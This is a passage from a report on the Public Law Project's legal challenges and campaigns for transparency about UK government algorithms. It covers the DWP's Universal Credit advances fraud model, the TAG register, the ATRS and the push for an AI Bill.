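The DWP's main defence is that an official always makes the decision. The department also says that fraud in advances has been a large problem and that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding it. Demanding evidence from every claimant would burden many more honest people. When an official approves a request the model referred, the median delay is one day. This is probably a minor inconvenience for most people, though a median does not show how long the slowest cases take.

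PLP responds that the official becomes involved too late. In 2024 it wrote to the DWP on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, an advice charity, to warn of a possible judicial review (Public Law Project, 2024). PLP argued in the letter that choosing whom to check, which it called "automated triaging", is itself an automated decision because no person is involved when the model flags a request. Among other grounds, it argued that the DWP had kept its criteria secret, unlawfully delegated its powers to software and breached data protection law.

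The argument is based on a real gap in the department's defence, but it may be difficult to win in court because a judge might not regard a referral that usually causes a day's delay as serious enough for the special protection in data protection law.

The letter also challenged the suspension of existing Universal Credit payments, which PLP suspected was happening automatically or before any meaningful review. The DWP has publicly denied this. In a January 2022 parliamentary debate, the MP Kate Osamor had described 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, who lost their payments while the department's Risk Review Team examined their claims. The DWP later told an FOI requester that this team used data matching, which compares claimants' details with other records, and not the advances model. The suspensions are therefore not evidence about the model, though their effect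 on claimants was much more severe. No judgment on either part of the challenge appears to be public.

Figures on the model's savings later strengthened PLP's case. Peter Schofield, the DWP's most senior civil servant, told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. Officials had rejected about 7,000 of the requests it identified, which Trendall calculates is about 2,300 a year, or less than 0.2% of the number of advances paid. Selman said the disclosure "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". The DWP did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

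Schofield added that the department's improved controls had indirectly prevented a "considerably larger" amount of fraud. This is plausible, since people who expect a check may not try to cheat, and figures for direct savings would not include that effect. The DWP estimates that annual fraud and error in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. But Schofield was describing all the controls together, so the model's share of the indirect savings is unknown. Without that figure, the DWP has not shown that the model's benefit justifies the disparities.

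### Outside scrutiny and a new trial

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, has investigated the DWP's algorithms separately from PLP. It obtained internal fairness analyses of the advances model and several pilot tools. These analyses showed disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness, according to the group's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. The group estimates that the advances model scores about a million requests a year, and wants the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. It also says the DWP now withholds some kinds of information it used to disclose.

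The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK after Brexit, reached a more favourable conclusion in August 2026. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) said the IMA was satisfied that the safeguards were effective and these citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage. IMA staff had visited the DWP and seen classified information, which assured them that the model did not use nationality as a risk factor.

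The IMA saw evidence that PLP and the public cannot see, so its view deserves some weight. But leaving nationality out of a model does not rule out indirect discrimination, and the DWP's figures showed a large difference. The IMA did not explain how it reconciled those figures with its conclusion. EU citizens may have fared better than the other non-UK nationals the DWP had grouped them with, or retraining may have narrowed the gap. Trendall reported in April that the DWP was expected to publish details of the retraining during 2026.

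That October, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. In its reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP gave none of these figures but said that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with its account of the advances model, which sends requests to reviewing officials, but the DWP did not mention that model in its reply.

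In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the DWP was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that officials use these reviews to check whether people already receiving Universal Credit are getting the right amount. The DWP had previously told an FOI requester that it used automation in the reviews but no machine learning. It says staff will still make all the decisions.

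A wrong selection could have greater consequences than with an advance. A review can require someone to produce a lot of evidence about a claim they already depend on, and one man told Big Brother Watch that the demands had put him under "psychological strain". If the DWP adopts the new model, it could still truthfully give Parliament the same answer it gave Spencer, because reviewers would see the claims before any fraud investigator did.

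## The TAG register and the campaign for compulsory disclosure, 2023–2026

On 9 February 2023, eight days after the First-tier Tribunal dismissed its appeal over the marriage-screening criteria, PLP launched the Tracking Automated Government (TAG) register, a public database of the automated tools it had found across government. The register initially listed 41 tools. PLP built it for lawyers, researchers, journalists and anyone who suspected that software had played a part in a decision about them.

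### What the register shows

Users can choose a public authority and see which tools PLP knows it uses. The list covers large departments such as the Home Office, the DWP and the Ministry of Defence, as well as police forces, several councils and Ofqual, the exams regulator. An entry sets out how a tool works, which factors it relies on and what is known about its unequal effects (Public Law Project, 2023). PLP adds a warning where it sees a risk of discrimination, or where the authority has not done an equality or data protection impact assessment. It also rates each tool's transparency as low, medium or high.

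Border Force, which polices the UK's ports and airports, has a tool of the kind the register covers. The Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2023) described it in *Information Law and Automated Governance* when discussing the register. According to the Home Office, the software takes in large volumes of data from various sources, then sorts and matches it so that officers can "find patterns and generate intelligence". This description outlines how the tool works but omits which patterns make someone worth stopping and whether travellers of some nationalities attract more attention than others. A traveller stopped by officers could learn from it that software might have been involved, and could then ask the Home Office for its impact assessments, but would not learn why the officers had picked them.

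By October 2023 the register held 55 tools. Stuart shared PLP's figures for 2 August 2024 in *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*, a thread on the welfare advisers' forum rightsnet. PLP rated 38 of the 55 tools low for transparency, 16 medium and one high. The government had published an assessment of the effects on protected groups for only 27 of the tools (49.1%). PLP rated five of the seven DWP entries low, including the four pilot models.

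PLP also calculated that 46 of the tools (83.6%) had come to light or become better understood only through FOI requests. This suggests that authorities volunteered little, but PLP relies heavily on FOI requests to find tools, so its list was likely to consist of tools that such requests can uncover.

The total has not visibly grown since October 2023, when it stood at 55. Public Law Project (PLP) gave the same figure for 2025 when it announced a new research project. Government use of AI expanded over those two years, so PLP has more likely slowed its additions than run out of tools to add. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much automation the state uses. A council with no entry may have no such tools, or PLP may not have found them.

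Entries can also go out of date without PLP knowing. For example, an entry based on PLP's original documents about the marriage tool would not have included the Home Office's later change of criteria.

At the launch, Ariane Adam, then PLP's legal director, overstated what the register shows when she said that anyone could now see "whether decisions about them are made by a robot instead of a human". Someone refused a Universal Credit advance can learn from the register that the DWP runs a model on such requests, but not whether the model picked out theirs.

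### The government's own records

The official equivalent is the ATRS, a voluntary standard introduced in 2021 by the Central Digital and Data Office, a government technology team. PLP thought from the start that a voluntary standard would not be enough. Its feedback on the trial version, *Algorithmic Transparency Standard Pilot* (2022), described developing disclosure obligations as "an essential step" towards fairer use of algorithms.

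According to Adam, the government's records described only six tools in current use when the TAG register opened. The Public Law Project, a small charity with no access to departments' files, had documented nearly seven times as many. Some shortfall in the government's records was to be expected, because the standard was little more than a year old.

In early 2024 ministers announced that the ATRS would become a requirement for government departments. They put the requirement in guidance rather than legislation. Public Law Project's *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent* describes the charity's letter to Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, asking for an explicit legal obligation. The data bill then before Parliament fell a few months later, when the prime minister called a general election.

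That August, officials told the *Guardian* that a public register would "shortly" name tools that campaigners had challenged, according to an extract posted in Stuart's thread. The tools' uses included detecting sham marriages and benefit fraud. The DWP published its record for the advances model 16 months later, more than three years after it first disclosed the trial.

A department that publishes a record late or leaves a tool out breaks government policy but no statute. Outsiders also have no complete list of tools to check the official repository against, so they cannot tell what share of tools it covers. The TAG register is still useful, even with old entries, because a journalist can check it for tools that have no official record.

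### The case for a legal duty

PLP's basic argument is that people cannot challenge a system if they do not know officials used it. Discrimination law, data protection law and judicial review already offer some protection. But Leslie (2024) wrote in *AI and automation* that PLP's research suggested the routes to redress were not working as they should, largely because of a lack of transparency. In *Automated state decision-making*, Leslie also shared PLP's techniques for working out whether automation has affected a client's case, which lawyers would have little use for if officials routinely told people.

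Time limits make the problem worse, because a claim for judicial review must normally start within three months of the decision. PLP's dispute over the marriage tool's criteria lasted more than three years, so a couple who had waited for the outcome before going to court would have been far too late.

Part of the case for compulsory disclosure is that voluntary disclosure has failed. This was clearly true in 2023 but is less clear now. Departments have been under instructions to publish since 2024, and the DWP's equality assessment of July 2025 was much fuller than anything PLP had obtained through FOI requests. Disclosure has been slow and partial, but it has improved. A statute would still help, because ministers can change guidance whenever they like and courts can enforce an Act more readily.

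PLP concludes that the law should require public bodies to publish records of their tools and tell the people affected. Publication mainly helps researchers and campaigners, who can compare tools and look for patterns. It does little for a claimant who has never heard of the ATRS. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) recommended that public bodies mention the ATRS, with a link to the records, wherever a tool will affect people, so that they know about it before the decision. On the form for a Universal Credit advance, that might be one extra sentence. Most applicants would probably ignore it, as they ignore privacy notices, but an adviser helping someone after a refusal would know where to look.

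#### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

The departments' usual objection has little force against a simple notice. Telling claimants that software may select their request for checking does not reveal what the software looks for. The DWP already says publicly that it uses the advances model, so it evidently does not think that this disclosure alone would make the model ineffective.

The objection is stronger for criteria and thresholds, and the tribunals accepted it in the marriage tool case. A disclosure law would almost certainly contain a law enforcement exemption that departments could use to leave out the most informative parts of a record.

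The effect of compulsory disclosure would depend heavily on who checked the exemptions. In its evidence to the Science and Technology Committee, Public Law Project proposed oversight by an independent regulator, which could be a new body or the Information Commissioner's Office. A regulator could examine the withheld material in private, as the Independent Monitoring Authority did when it visited the DWP. But it might side with the department, as the Information Commissioner did over the marriage criteria.

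#### Does publication lead to redress?

The published figures on the marriage tool and the advances model have not led to any known court ruling. In both cases, people outside government had evidence of unequal effects but no quick way to act on it.

In its evidence to the committee, PLP asked for a specialist regulator that ordinary people could use and a forum for complaints about government systems, as well as publication. These may matter more to individuals than the register does, because someone left short of money by a wrongly refused advance is unlikely to bring a judicial review, even with perfect information.

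#### Is the existing law enough?

Huq reads *Tameside* to mean that officials who rely heavily on a system should already be investigating whether it is suitable and reliable. How much they must investigate depends partly on the legislation they are applying. Huq cites *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case in which the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

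If Huq is right, departments already have a duty to find out whether their tools work, even without a new Act, but the duty is modest. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that an authority breaches this duty only if the missing information is so central that the decision is irrational without it. It is not enough that further inquiries would have been sensible. An authority that had tested its software reasonably well some time ago could probably satisfy the duty.

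Huq's argument best fits a system that gives an official a score or recommendation to act on. It is harder to apply to the advances model, because the official never sees the score. A claimant would probably have to argue, as PLP did in its 2024 letter to the DWP, that choosing whom to check is itself a decision.

More importantly for PLP's case, a duty on officials to inform themselves does not oblige them to inform anyone else. In judicial review, public bodies owe a duty of candour, which requires them to be open with the court about the relevant facts, but this mainly helps people who already know enough to start a claim. Huq's argument would strengthen some of those claims but would not help people who do not know they have a claim.

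Judges have also recognised limits to the existing law. In a November 2025 lecture, Lord Sales (2025) set out to explore how judicial review "is and is not yet adequately suited" to scrutinising AI and automated decisions.

### PLP and the government's plans for AI

PLP has made its case under successive governments. The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 proposed to leave AI largely to existing regulators, without new legislation. PLP organised a joint statement in reply, in which it and 29 other organisations and individuals called for a specialist regulator. Public Law Project's *AI white paper consultation response* (2023) says the regulator should be able to audit public bodies' tools proactively. Proactive audits matter because a regulator that waited for complaints would miss any tool the public did not suspect existed.

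Labour won the general election in July 2024. Ellie Jones, writing for the Legal Action Group that year, criticised the previous government's "light touch" and said that one set of rules for all AI could never have worked. Jones wanted legislation designed for the public sector, where automation creates particular risks for accountability.

In an October 2024 report on transparency, produced with the law firm Fieldfisher, PLP set out what such legislation might borrow from abroad. The researchers compared how well transparency requirements reportedly worked in Canada, the United States, France, Japan and the European Union, and concluded that the UK lacked robust rules that people could enforce in law. *Around the world in AI regulation* (Leslie, 2024) summarises the findings.

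Canada and France had been PLP's preferred models since at least January 2023, because both have compulsory schemes under which public bodies notify individuals. France's scheme is in an Act, the Law for a Digital Republic, while Canada's is in a directive that the Treasury Board issues to federal departments. The Canadian example therefore supports compulsory notice, but it does not show that the requirement has to be in a statute.

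The government introduced its Data (Use and Access) Bill that same month, and PLP lobbied for changes to it but did not get the duty it wanted. The Act that Parliament passed in June 2025 gives people a right to information about significant decisions made by software alone, but it contains no general duty to publish ATRS records or to tell people when an official has used software to help make a decision. Most of the tools PLP has fought over only help officials decide, at least by the government's account, so the right to information would not cover them.

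Meanwhile, ministers were trying to speed up the adoption of AI. In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which encouraged public services to pilot promising uses of AI and expand the successful ones. Counsel's *Good decision-making* quotes the government's stated intention to "mainline AI into the veins of this enterprising nation". More pilots would probably mean more tools that outsiders struggle to follow. PLP had given the DWP's four pilot models a low transparency rating more than a year after the department began testing them.

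A slower route to legislation also opened in 2025. Sharpe Pritchard's *Algorithm and State* reported that the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, had included public-sector automated decision-making among ten new projects in its 14th programme. The Commission's recommendations will go to Parliament, which does not have to accept them.

#### What information a claimant needs

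With money from the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, PLP has since begun to examine its own argument more closely. Arianne Griffith, Caroline Selman and Joseph Summers lead the project. They are asking what information people need to bring an effective public law claim about an automated system, and at what stage they need it. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*, the work has three phases:

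1. The researchers map existing judicial reviews and analyse selected cases to see how the available information affected the claimants' choices. They also interview lawyers and others involved in litigation, and hold focus groups that include public officials.
2. They compare what claimants need with what current sources provide, including ATRS records, FOI requests, data protection rights and the duty of candour.
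3. They draft reforms and test them in workshops with the people they interviewed and with government officials.

This should produce a more precise case than a general demand for openness. To write a first legal letter, a claimant may only need to know that a tool exists and roughly what it does. A claim of indirect discrimination requires figures for different groups, and the court may need the tool's criteria to judge whether the department could have used a fairer method. Including officials should also show how much work each kind of disclosure would involve, which PLP's earlier arguments covered less fully.

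By late 2026 PLP had published a report, *Missing Pieces: Transparency and Accountability in Public Body Automated (and Automated Assisted) Decision-making*. PLP introduces it by claiming that people cannot scrutinise or challenge decisions affecting their rights because the current ways of finding information about AI and automation are inadequate. "Automated assisted" covers decisions that officials make with the help of software.

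### The call for an AI Bill

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, backed much of what PLP had been asking for. The committee had spent more than a year on its inquiry and received over 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the law as "patchy and confused" and found that people were often unaware that AI was affecting them. It recommended a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

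In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said the aim was to ensure that people "know when AI is being used in the decisions that affect you". This was close to PLP's own starting point, but many other organisations had made similar arguments, so the agreement does not show that PLP persuaded the committee.

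PLP concentrates on the public bodies that use a tool, while the committee was particularly concerned about technology companies that pass legal responsibility on to their customers. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including duties of due diligence for developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions. Duties on developers would help a council that buys a system it cannot inspect, but they would change less at the Home Office, which built its own marriage tool and already had the relevant information.

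The government had two months to respond, until 14 November. Andy Burnham had become prime minister during the summer, and the committee was encouraged that the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, would now attend Cabinet. The government missed the deadline and appears not to have responded by early December.

Shameem Ahmad signed a letter of protest to Burnham on behalf of PLP, alongside representatives of nine other organisations. The letter, dated 17 November, appeared on 1 December as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The signatories asked for an AI Bill with binding duties at every stage of a system's development and use, an independent regulator and a ban on technologies incompatible with human rights. They also wanted the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

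Their last condition was that the bill contain no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights. Ministers may find this the hardest to accept, since the Home Office and the DWP have relied on the law enforcement exemption throughout their disputes with PLP. The letter does not explain whether a bill could meet this condition and still exempt any fraud or immigration criteria from disclosure.
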